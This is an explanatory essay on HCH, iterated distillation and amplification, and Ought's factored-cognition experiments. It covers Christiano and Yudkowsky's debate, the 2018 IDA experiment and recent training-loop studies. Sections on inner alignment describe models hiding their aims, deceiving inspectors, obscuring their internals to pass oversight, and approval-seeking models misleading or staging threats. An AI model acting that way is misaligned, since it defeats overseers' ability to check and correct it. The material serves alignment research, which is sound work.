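Yudkowsky's test case was a group of people who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and clever enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He thought the group could succeed only by running an intelligent program step by step without understanding it. The group would then have the ability, but their good intentions would not control the result. If the program searched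 for outputs that the people approved of, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them.

The objection is a problem for two uses of HCH. The tree may be too weak to serve as a target for AI training if the people in it have to understand everything important, but its answers may not express anyone's enlightened judgement if they don't have to. The objection doesn't affect HCH as a model of computation, and Hubinger's proofs rely on people carrying out steps they don't need to understand.

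Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He said he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole, and he agreed that aligned people could still end up running a misaligned search, in which case the plan would fail. He also accepted that dividing the work can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even with little time each, to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces.

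The remaining disagreement is about how much thinking can be split up, and the answer probably varies between tasks. Someone choosing where to buy a house could spend years visiting every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and comparing them on safety, price and walkability. Many copies could divide this work with little loss, since a report on one neighbourhood doesn't depend on the others. Learning calculus is harder to divide because each idea builds on earlier ones that the learner has absorbed through practice. A copy who works for one day can leave only notes, and the next copy has one day to read them and make progress. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he doubted what copies with short lives and limited ability could do. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel.

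In his later work on universality, Christiano tries to state what the tree would need. In computer science, a system is universal if it can run any program, and Ought notes that recursion with pointers meets this standard. Christiano wanted something stronger. Roughly, a group of people is universal in his sense if, for any computation they have to oversee, they can take into account all the knowledge that can in effect be attributed to that computation. For example, if a program in the tree has found a way to manipulate its users, the people have to be able to find this out. A group that blindly runs a clever program is universal in the ordinary sense but may fail Christiano's test completely. His idea makes Yudkowsky's objection more precise but doesn't answer it, because nobody has proved that a tree of ordinary people passes the test.

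Christiano also suggested running experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Yudkowsky also doubted that a model could copy people accurately enough, but that doubt doesn't apply to HCH, which assumes perfect copies.

### Messages that corrupt the person

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs designed to mislead them, and people may have similar weaknesses. A threat, flattery or a persuasive argument for a false conclusion can change someone's mind. HCH puts copies of one person, all with the same weaknesses, into millions of situations that the person has never faced. If one message in a million corrupted its reader, a tree of 12 million people would contain about twelve corrupted readers.

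William Saunders discussed one response in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post that drew on comments by Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals. The overseer is the person who answers the questions and whose behaviour the model learns. A high-bandwidth overseer reads whole documents and brings ordinary human understanding to them, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only a small piece at a time, perhaps a few words, which leaves little room for a manipulative argument. If there are few enough possible inputs, researchers could also check in advance how the person responds to each one.

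Pointers make this possible in principle. In a scheme called meta-execution, which Ought also describes, nobody reads a question in full. When someone would normally decide what to do next, a separate tree of people decides instead. The people in that tree receive the question as a label and open it piece by piece, down to single words or letters if necessary. Text that would mislead someone who read all of it may then do no harm. But every step now needs its own tree. If each of these had 156 people (five subquestions each, three levels deep), the earlier tree of 12 million would grow to about 1.9 billion.

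Low bandwidth also reduces what people can do. Saunders reports that Christiano accepted this for some tasks. Someone who sees only fragments of a sentence can't translate it as well as someone who reads it whole. A bilingual reader chooses the right word without being able to explain how, and a low-bandwidth system would have to replace that skill with explicit steps. Before training starts, researchers therefore need to know how to break tasks into tiny pieces.

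The pieces also have to keep the system corrigible, meaning open to correction by its user. Saunders gives an example of a sensible-looking split that fails to do this. To find out what action a user wants, one person could work out the user's values and another could choose the best action according to them. The second person would then optimise for a description of the user's values that may be wrong, and nothing in the procedure would make them check with the user.

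In the extreme case, the low-bandwidth overseer is a lookup table with a prepared response for every possible input. Researchers would then have to find and fix every mistake in the table, and most of the reasoning would have to go into designing it. People who follow a manual have some advantage over a table, because they can notice a typo in a question and still answer sensibly. But smaller pieces leave less room for this kind of judgement. Low bandwidth may make HCH a safer target for training, but it weakens the claim that the answers express a person's enlightened judgement.

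## Training a model to imitate a person with helpers: IDA

HCH assumes perfect copies of a person, and more of them than anyone could employ. IDA replaces the copies with a machine-learning model that can start untrained and learns to imitate the person it is helping. The person and the model produce the training signal together, so the signal can improve as the model does.

### The loop

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) gives the procedure as pseudocode. H is the human overseer and A is the model.

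```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

Amplify stands for the person working with many copies of A, and Distill trains the next A to give that team's answers directly.

The person stays the same throughout, and only the helpers change. A reader of Cotra's post objected that the helpers would be useless in the first round because they answer at random. Another reader replied that the person can ignore them and do the task alone, so the first round trains A to imitate the person. In the second round, the helpers can handle easy questions, so the person can use them to answer slightly harder ones. A then learns to answer those directly.

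Cotra's example is a personal assistant. The person asks one copy of A to find a time for a client's regular team meetings, another to order the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, and then combines the results. This takes more time and computation than giving everything to one copy, but the decisions should be better. The next model learns to make the same decisions in one step. Cotra assumes that the first model is already nearly as capable as the person, but the loop can start from a much weaker model. A commenter called the assumption misleading and reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

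*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that includes comments by Christiano, points out that a round is useful only if amplification adds more ability than distillation then loses. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the loop would arrive at HCH with unlimited data, model size and training time.

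### The resemblance to AlphaGo Zero

A similar loop had already produced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves. A slower procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these suggestions to decide which continuations to explore, and finds better moves than the network suggested. The network then learns to predict the moves the search selected, which improves the next search. Progress stops when the network already predicts the moves the search will select.

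The general method is called expert iteration because the slow procedure acts as an expert for the fast model to learn from. Christiano points out that it doesn't require a program to play against itself and researchers have also used it on single-player games.

| | AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | A network that suggests moves | A |
| Slower and better process | Tree search guided by the network | A person working with copies of A |
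| What the fast model learns | To predict the search's choice of move | To predict the team's answer |
| What makes an answer good | The rules of Go, which determine who wins | The person's way of splitting questions and combining answers |

The last row shows the important difference. OpenAI, where Christiano worked at the time, explained that expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification has to build one. A person has to take part in iterated amplification because their choices are the only definition of the goal.

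Yudkowsky used Go to show what can go wrong when training without a score. In his example, a network picks slightly better moves if it runs for longer. Someone trains another network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, lets the new network run for 200 more, and repeats the process. If running the original network for longer eventually stops improving its moves, this will never produce a strong player. The process wouldn't reveal this, because nobody checks who wins. IDA likewise depends on the person's judgement continuing to improve with more help.

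### Comparing two transit systems

The choice between two transit designs shows what the splitting involves for a realistic question. A shortened version of the tree that Christiano and colleagues drew up looks like this:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of users would each design serve well or badly? For each of them, what matters most: reliability, coverage or cost?
  - How many people would use it? How many use the current system, how accurate are those counts, and where is the trend heading?
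  - How well would it run? How often would it be out of service, and how long would people wait?
- Which design costs less?
  - What would construction and maintenance cost, judging by similar projects?
  - What would it do to the landscape, and how much would building it disrupt the city?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later? What interest would it pay on its debt, what could the money earn elsewhere, and how much does it prefer benefits now for their own sake?
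- What could go wrong with each design?

Christiano and colleagues hope that A will learn the value judgements in this tree, such as how to weigh present costs against future ones, from how the person combines answers. A could eventually help with the weighing too.

In each round of training, the person asks only the first-level questions and copies of A answer them directly, so nobody has to build the whole tree. A can answer them because in earlier rounds it learned to imitate teams that had split those questions further. The finished model doesn't contain the tree and may solve the problem in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving pieces independently is often much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

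They also argue that coordinating copies of a model is easier than managing people. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The copies can work one after another on tasks that don't split into parallel parts. They also have no office politics or conflicting interests, since each has been trained only to solve the problem it receives. Human organisations have these problems and still often outperform individuals.

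The 10% advantage still has to exceed what distillation loses, and nobody could measure either quantity for a transit system. If splitting the question badly made the team's answer worse than a single copy's, A would learn the worse answer. The first experiment therefore used problems with known answers.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the person H to decompose the questions. They evaluated A against the correct answers but didn't use those answers to train it.

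Real people would be too slow to help answer every training question, so the experiment included a second model, H′, that learned to imitate H. H′ only had to learn which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies, which is easier than learning to solve the whole task. As A improved, H received different subanswers and responded differently, so H′ had to keep learning throughout. Four processes ran in parallel:

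1. H answered sample questions with A's help, and the software recorded every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. H′ learned from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with A's help.
4. A learned to give the answers from the third process directly, without any subquestions.

The table shows the tasks at full size, with the number of times the experiment consulted H for each.

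| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after a rearrangement of 64 items is applied k times? | Apply it half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
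| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |

H never saw a whole problem. H could ask "primitive questions" about single facts, such as where the rearrangement sends item 8, and the software immediately supplied the correct answer. A never received a correct answer to a hard question from outside, but every chain of subquestions could end in reliable facts, an advantage that a person comparing transit systems wouldn't have.

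Permutation powering shows how the ability builds up. Write σ(x) for the place where the rearrangement sends x, and σᵏ(x) for the result of applying it k times. H follows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

For thirteen applications, k is 6, so σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). Suppose there are only eight items, and σ moves them around the cycle 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1. To find σ¹³(1), H needs three answers:

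| Question | Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is σ⁶(1)? | A | 3 |
| What is σ⁶(3)? | A | 8 |
| What is σ(8)? | The software, as a primitive question | 5 |

H therefore answers 5. It needed the reply to the first question before it could ask the second. A can answer that σ⁶(1) is 3 because it learned from a team that had asked for σ³(1), which is 2, and then σ³(2), which is 3. H can find a cube without A's help by asking three primitive questions. A can therefore learn the second and third powers first, then powers 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63.

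Accuracy falls slightly with each level. A is always slightly less accurate than the team it imitates, and the team working one level up is slightly less accurate than A was on the level below, because it needs two correct answers from A. If A got 99% of the questions about σ⁶ right and its mistakes were independent, the team would get about 0.99² = 98% of the questions about σ¹³ right.

A simple model shows how copying errors could accumulate. Let q be the chance that A copies a team's answer correctly and rₙ be A's accuracy on level n. If mistakes are independent and never cancel out, then r₁ = q and rₙ₊₁ = q × rₙ². A's accuracy over the five levels is q, q³, q⁷, q¹⁵ and q³¹. With q at 99%, A would answer only about 73% of the highest-level questions correctly, but with q at 99.9% it would answer about 97% correctly. Distillation therefore has to be very accurate when the tree is deep.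 During training, the problems grew in stages from 8 items to 64, and only when A matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

The shortest-path task works differently, because H doesn't always make the question smaller. To find the first point on the way from s to t, H asks A the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking A again or by picking a random neighbour of s. H checks that each candidate is a neighbour of s, asks A how far each one is from t and keeps the closer one. The result is slightly better than A's guess, so A can improve by learning from it. In HCH, passing a question on unchanged was a problem because it could go on forever or allow any answer at all, but here H adds new information and a comparison each time.

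A learned all five tasks with what Christiano and colleagues call "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with supervised learning from the correct answers. Even the most demanding task took only 24,000 queries to H, at least 400 times fewer than the tens of millions of correct examples that supervised learning needed. This reduces the expert's work, but A still had to train on a very large number of questions, with H′ helping to produce the answers.

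IDA used about twice as much computation per question because producing the answers took about as long as learning from them. Each answer required 3 to 10 calls to both A and H′, but A trained on it about ten times before the software discarded it. Another processor produced the answers in parallel, so training didn't take longer. A also read each problem once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

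Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it. All five tasks had answers that a program could check, while IDA is meant for tasks where nobody can check the answer. The researchers expected that in many important applications A would be trained to maximise a reward derived from the team, but they didn't test this. Their initial training questions already covered every subquestion H would ask. For a real task, the designers would have to work out in advance what those subquestions might be.

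### Whether alignment survives each round

The five tasks involve no human values, so they can't test IDA's main promise that a model can become far more capable than people and still try to do what they want. Cotra presents IDA as a way to avoid a trade-off between ability and safety. Training a model on the consequences of its actions can produce new strategies but relies on a proxy for what people want. Narrow methods, which train the model to imitate people or reward each action that looks reasonable, are safer but keep it close to human ability. IDA uses a narrow method in every round and relies on amplification for the extra ability.

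The safety argument is a proof by induction. The first model imitates the person, so it should share the person's aims. A well-meaning person working with well-meaning helpers should form a well-meaning team, and a model that imitates the team should be well-meaning too. The same argument applies to the next round. Yudkowsky uses a Chinese room argument to dispute the claim about the team. The claim that a model imitating the team would be well-meaning has separate problems.

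It is unclear exactly what each round has to preserve. A weak model may behave well only because it isn't capable of doing harm, so its good behaviour is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Each team therefore also has to judge correctly whether its successor is safe, and the successor has to be able to judge the model after it. Small risks also add up. If each round had an independent 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of it surviving 1,000 rounds would be about 37%. One proposed remedy is reliability amplification, in which several copies do the same step and check each other.

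**Imitation errors.** Yudkowsky argued that the safety of an imitation depends on how it is imperfect. A model that behaved exactly like a trustworthy person, only slightly less intelligent, would be nearly as safe as that person. But a model that merely fools human judges could differ from the person in any way the judges can't detect. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It is easy to test whether the program works, but much harder to be sure that it doesn't also make the computer send out hidden radio signals.

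An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model that could imitate a person perfectly might therefore have to be more capable than any human, and the danger would then exist before the first round ended. Christiano agreed that IDA can't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped for models that might make many mistakes but would never work towards something harmful, and he accepted that this requires separate safeguards.

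**A model with its own aims.** Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment, whether the training target is a good one, from inner alignment, whether the model pursues that target. A model could give the answers the team wants during training and still have other aims that it acts on later. Imitating a well-meaning team doesn't rule this out, because training only compares the model's answers with the team's.

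Hubinger considers two ways to check for this. In intermittent oversight, the person and copies of the previous model inspect the new one from time to time, examining its internal workings and trying inputs designed to make it misbehave. The inspectors are always at least as strong as any team the model has learned to imitate. But the model may become stronger than those teams by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Even a weaker model might be able to hide its aims, especially if it had already started deceiving people before an inspection.

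In relaxed adversarial training, the inspectors' estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe becomes part of the training signal. This could steer the model away from deception before it starts, but it could also teach the model to pass inspections by making its internal workings harder to read, the same problem as with any other proxy used in training. Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property called myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches HCH's answer, without considering the answer's consequences.

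Any such inspection has to find out why the model acts as it does, because the model may act well in order to gain trust. Christiano hopes that supervision is easier when the supervisor is stronger than the model being supervised. In IDA, the supervisor is a team of models that are each weaker than the one they supervise, so this hope depends on the same assumption as amplification, that such a team can understand more than any of its members.

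The team can also train the model with ratings of its answers instead of answers to copy. Hubinger calls the copying version imitative amplification and the ratings version approval-based amplification.

| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | To give the answer the team would give | To give the answer the team would rate highest |
| Where the loop leads in theory | HCH, a tree made only of people | A tree in which people alternate with models that seek approval |
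| Main advantage | The model gains nothing by persuading anyone | The model can offer good ideas that the team would recognise but not think of |
| Main danger | The team may be unable to produce a good enough answer | The model may learn to give convincing but bad answers |

In his comments on the 2020 summary, Christiano said he preferred approval. He stressed that the ratings would come from a person with AI helpers, because an unaided person wouldn't understand what the model was doing. A commenter on Cotra's post thought imitation was safe but the version with rewards was not. Another asked whether a model rewarded for reasonable-looking actions would create situations in which some action looked especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat to be seen defeating it. The reply was that it could, depending on how far ahead the model plans and how people calculate the reward.

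Hubinger sees the same difficulty throughout the approval-based tree, because it contains many models that each have an incentive to mislead the person above them. The loop would again lead to HCH if the person rated each answer by how closely it matched what they would have said before seeing it. But the person would then give lower ratings to good ideas they hadn't thought of, so approval would lose much of its advantage.

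**Staying competitive.** These safeguards take computation, and developers may not use a safe method that needs much more of it than an unsafe one. According to the 2020 summary, Christiano estimated that a safe system has to be about 90% as efficient as its unsafe alternatives. He told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. Cotra notes that a trained IDA model shouldn't take more computation to run than any other model, but she left open how much its training would take. The twofold increase in computation in the 2018 experiment is only a rough guide, since the experiment included no inspections and no real people. Hubinger adds that training could take too much computation to be practical if models rarely passed their inspections. He expected imitation to be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control.

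### Training loops in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often train language models on text that other models wrote, so researchers can test one of the worries about IDA, that a small flaw might grow as models learn from their predecessors. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models an unusual trait and then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The seven traits included flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck. Another language model rated, on a scale up to 100, how strongly each trait showed. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

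| Training method | Where each cycle starts | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the previous model's answers | The original model | Mostly stayed the same or faded |
| Imitating documents the previous model wrote | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Learning to prefer the previous model's answers | The previous model | Grew reliably in many runs |
| Learning to prefer the previous model's answers | The original model | Mostly stayed the same or faded |

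Traits rarely grew under imitation, and small changes in the setup could prevent it. The belief in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the trait did grow, the model's writing usually got worse, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emojis. With more data, another trait stayed at about the same level for 20 cycles. Imitation therefore didn't remove an existing flaw, but it rarely made it worse.

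These results are mildly encouraging for imitative amplification and less so for approval-based amplification. But the preference training assumed that users always prefer the newer model's answers to the original's, so it rewarded every step away from the original. A person who disliked the trait would have given it low ratings. The imitation runs also restarted from the original model each time, while the 2018 experiment kept training the same one. Most importantly, nobody in these experiments split up questions or combined the answers. IDA tries to make each training target better than the model's own output, and Roe and colleagues didn't test what happens to a flaw when the target is better.

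Some recent work uses the vocabulary of IDA for a different method. The "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in *SAGE-32B* (2026) trains a model on five million examples of a larger DeepSeek model using software tools. For every correct command, the developers add three faulty ones, such as one with a flight date in the past, and the model learns to recognise them as errors. It also learns to repair its own failed attempts using a critique. The training signal comes from an existing stronger model, rather than from a team that includes copies of the student as in IDA, so this method doesn't show how anyone could supervise the strongest model.

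The largest recent improvements in reasoning came from a loop that is closer to AlphaGo Zero. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines it, a language model earns a reward if its output matches a known correct solution. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can often check the result. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-documented early example. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* describes four stages of training:

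1. The model learns from worked examples that an earlier model, R1-Zero, produced.
2. It practises on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning until it stops improving.
3. It produces many answers, the developers keep the good ones, and it trains on those. About three-quarters of the material is reasoning problems and the rest general questions.
4. It goes through another round of reinforcement learning, which combines checkable problems with a reward model trained on preferences.

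The third stage resembles IDA's distillation, since the model learns from answers that took more computation than a single attempt. But selecting good answers replaces the person's role in IDA. For reasoning problems, that selection can rely on a known solution, and nobody has to decide how to break the problem up. R1-Zero learned to reason at length from reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. Models trained this way set themselves subgoals, check their work and go back when a line of reasoning fails. They learn whichever form of decomposition leads to correct answers, and people may not be able to follow or endorse it.

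The method also needs something to check answers against. *o1 a technical primer* reports that o1, the first reasoning model OpenAI introduced, in 2024, improved greatly on subjects with clear right answers but hardly at all on more subjective tasks such as creative writing. Later models are much stronger, but programs are still limited in what they can check. For general questions, R1's last training stage goes back to predicting human preferences, the proxy that IDA was designed to improve on.

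## Solving problems with people who see only one piece

When Christiano and colleagues tested IDA in 2018, a hand-written algorithm split the questions. This left open whether people can divide questions for which nobody has written an algorithm. Ought tried to find out with human volunteers, because the machine-learning systems of the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning.

### The hypothesis

Ought introduces the idea with a version of HCH in which each person has 15 minutes and up to 100 helpers. Someone who has never studied physics can't learn enough in 15 minutes to answer a question about spontaneously broken supersymmetry. Ought asks which tasks, if any, would still be impossible with the helpers.

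The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly splitting them into small, self-contained pieces. Ought divided the hypothesis into two questions. One is whether many people with a few minutes each can match a single person who works for as long as needed, on essentially all important tasks. The other is whether a large enough tree could outperform every other systematic way of solving problems. In a later comment on the talk that posed these questions, Ought added that the answers would also matter outside alignment, for example to anyone building tools for delegating mental work to others.

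A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem may not know that the problem is about physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, an engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows about the car. The question "What did cities pay per kilometre for metro tunnels built since 2010?" is self-contained, but "How much did the tunnel cost?" isn't, because the reader doesn't know which tunnel. Whoever writes a subtask has to know in advance what context will matter and include all of it.

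Ought set such a strict condition because it wanted a record of thinking that a model could learn from. Someone who studies a problem for a month accumulates knowledge that never appears on paper. If nobody works for more than a few minutes, everything that affects the answer has to be passed on in writing.

A reader of the Ought talk questioned this. In IDA the model learns only from the original question and the final answer, so it makes no difference to the model whether the answer came from a tree of isolated people or from a few experts in a room, and the experts would be more efficient. This is a good objection for questions that experts can answer, but IDA is meant for questions they can't, where someone has to assemble the answer from pieces. Experiments still have to use answerable questions, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether the tree got them right.

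Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* uses scalability as its standard for success. A mechanism is scalable if its solutions improve as it gets more resources, such as more hours of human work or better machine-learning components. With a scalable mechanism, a client could pay for more hours and count on a better answer.

### Ways to connect the pieces

HCH leaves open many practical details, and Ought's taxonomy of amplification methods works through them. The most basic choice is between iteration and recursion. In iteration, people work one after another, and each receives the problem, the previous person's partial answer and the number of turns left. With three turns, the formula is

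f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

In iteration, the innermost H is the person who goes first, starting from a blank page and knowing that two others will follow. If the task is to write an essay, this person might write an outline, which the second person turns into a draft and the third corrects. In recursion, as in HCH, a person writes separate questions for helpers who don't see the original problem. The helpers don't have to catch up on the work so far, as people do in iteration, but someone has to find the right questions.

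In practice, the tree can't grow forever, so each person gets a budget of calls to other people and decides how much of it each subquestion may use. For example, someone with 100 calls might allow 40 for a question about construction costs. If answering it takes only 25, the person has 75 left for other questions. When a reply arrives, Ought would have a different person continue from the first person's notes, so that nobody gains thinking time by waiting.

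What each person sees is called a workspace. In its simplest form it contains a question, the subquestions asked so far with their answers, and space for a reply. People can only add to it, so it may become too long to read in the time available. Ought therefore considers letting people overwrite numbered or lettered slots. In this example, someone has to estimate how many dimes would fill a bathtub:

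| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Slot A | The volume of a dime is 0.34 cubic centimetres | A list of five results, one from each approach |
| Slot B | A list of five ways to approach the question | The same list |

The page stays short, but the next person can't see that anyone looked up the volume of a dime. Someone who had worked on the problem from the start would remember it.

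Editing can't fix a mistake once a person has sent a reply, because the workspace then closes. A persistent workspace stays open, so no single person has to get a step right the first time. The question "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" might start with the answer "I don't know". Someone then adds a subquestion about the number of households, and someone else uses the reply to make a rough estimate. If a third person later corrects the number of households, the software marks the estimate as stale and asks another person to revise it. But since nobody sees more than one workspace, an algorithm has to choose which one people should work on next. Ought suggests that repeatedly going through all of them may be enough to reach good answers eventually, though perhaps not efficiently.

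Other mistakes, like the mismatched halves of the sentence that two Soylent workers shortened, don't appear in any single workspace. Reflection is a command that gives a person a pointer to the whole tree, which they can have others examine. They could ask which parts used most of the budget, or whether any part searched through more than a million options. The second question could help detect the kind of search that worried Yudkowsky. Reflection can also provide missing context. For example, a helper who doesn't know which unit to use can have someone check what the answer is for, without contacting the person who asked.

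The difficulty is that people who each see one piece would have to understand the whole tree. If they could do that, they could probably also solve many of the problems that reflection is meant to fix. Ought acknowledges that this requirement may be circular.

Meta-execution is a form of advance planning in which a separate tree of people chooses each step, whereas reflection means examining the work afterwards. If the task is to read a book and explain why a character did something, the people in the tree are asked "What action should we take in context #1?" One person learns that #1 is a question that starts with word #2, and another learns that #2 starts with the letter R. Together, they have to work out from such fragments that the next step is to look in the book.

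Software could save some of this work by caching, which means storing a person's response and reusing it whenever the same workspace comes up. Pointers make reuse much more common. To find the length of a list, someone can ask whether it is empty and, if it isn't, ask for the length of the list without its first item and add 1. They never look at the items, so the same steps work for every list. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering a prototype's questions by hand. The prototype could then evaluate all other expressions without human help.

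Elkins already knew the procedure, however. Caching avoids repeated work only after someone has found a good split. Reusing individual steps may also not save enough work. Ought pointed out that automating 90% of the actions wouldn't be enough if the number of actions grows exponentially. In the tree of 12 million people from the discussion of HCH, 1.2 million people would still have to work. This is why IDA trains a model to replace whole branches of the tree at once.

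### The relay

Ought wanted to run its tests on problems that seemed especially hard to split. One kind was a puzzle that people give up on at night and suddenly solve in the shower the next day. Another was a textbook exercise that is easy only for someone who has done the earlier ones. A third was checking a politician's claim, where people gradually form an impression they find hard to put into words.

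By July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person worked through a whole tree. It planned to compare these with trials in which different people handled the pieces, to find out how much harder isolation makes the work. Its next report, in December, covered two other kinds of experiment, iterative and recursive.

The iterative experiment was a relay of programmers that Ben Goldhaber ran from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes to work on a problem before handing over to someone who hadn't seen any of it. They shared a document for notes and a code editor. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require a program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are more than 190 million, so a player has to find a method of counting them and then write the code.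 Goldhaber's team expected each problem to take one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The relay ended when someone got the correct answer, which the website could check automatically.

In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them, but only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, and the players solved just four. Some of the individual chains show what happened:

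| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved, with each player building quickly on the last one's work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, but with significant progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, with an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved because of a bug that nobody found |

The bug in the 41-person chain was in a single line. The program had to track which digits a number contained, and this line recorded the first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player had enough time to extend the code, but not enough to understand a complex problem and check everything others had written. In CrowdForge, one worker's bad outline similarly spoiled a whole article, but in the chain nobody noticed what was wrong.

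Handing over the work also took time. One player described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read them. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a well-defined job. One problem about prime numbers, for example, needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes to write and didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. The players had to create such self-contained subtasks themselves, because the relay only limited their time and everyone could see the whole problem.

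Ought listed three strategies that seemed to help: spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next person, writing tests for parts of the program, and keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start. A small test of the line that recorded digits would probably have exposed the bug. But these strategies require players to hold back from solving as much as they can, and Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to get used to this.

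The players solved four problems in 48 hours, while one person would need 20 to 90 minutes. The researchers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They couldn't be sure because nobody had solved the same problems alone under controlled conditions. Ought also cautioned that the players varied widely in skill, and that some couldn't have solved these problems even without the time limit. They were mostly strangers, too, and couldn't be sure that earlier players hadn't made mistakes. Goldhaber later said that there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

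Another possible reason is lack of time. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is an average of 72 minutes each, about as long as one person would have needed. If a relay is even twice as slow as one person, we should expect most of these attempts to end unfinished, so the low success rate is weak evidence against the relay. The 41-person chain is more informative, though it is only one case. It had almost seven hours, over four times the longest estimate for one person, and still failed.

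### Trees of reading questions in Mosaic

The recursive experiments used Mosaic, a web app that gave each person one workspace and hid the rest of the tree. Over two months in late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. The participants came from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI and were much more familiar with the idea than the relay's volunteers. All but one session used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. In most sessions, a participant had 90 seconds per workspace to add a subquestion, use the answers to earlier ones or send a reply.

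Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this was harder than expected, so software took over. It prevented two people from working in the same workspace, shared the effort between the main questions and made sure subquestions were answered before anyone returned to the question above them. Participants could divide their remaining time among subquestions. They also had to agree on conventions, such as whether to return unused time or keep working until it ran out. They proposed many but didn't follow them consistently.

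The short time limit forced people to divide the work, but also made them frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. These limits still prevent anyone from reading the whole text, but leave people time to think about their piece.

Questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree. That is 6 to 24 times as long, and more in total working time if several people were working during those hours. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and would have become reliable with practice. Its overall impression was that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It added that the experiments probably hadn't yet reached the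 hardest part of the problem.
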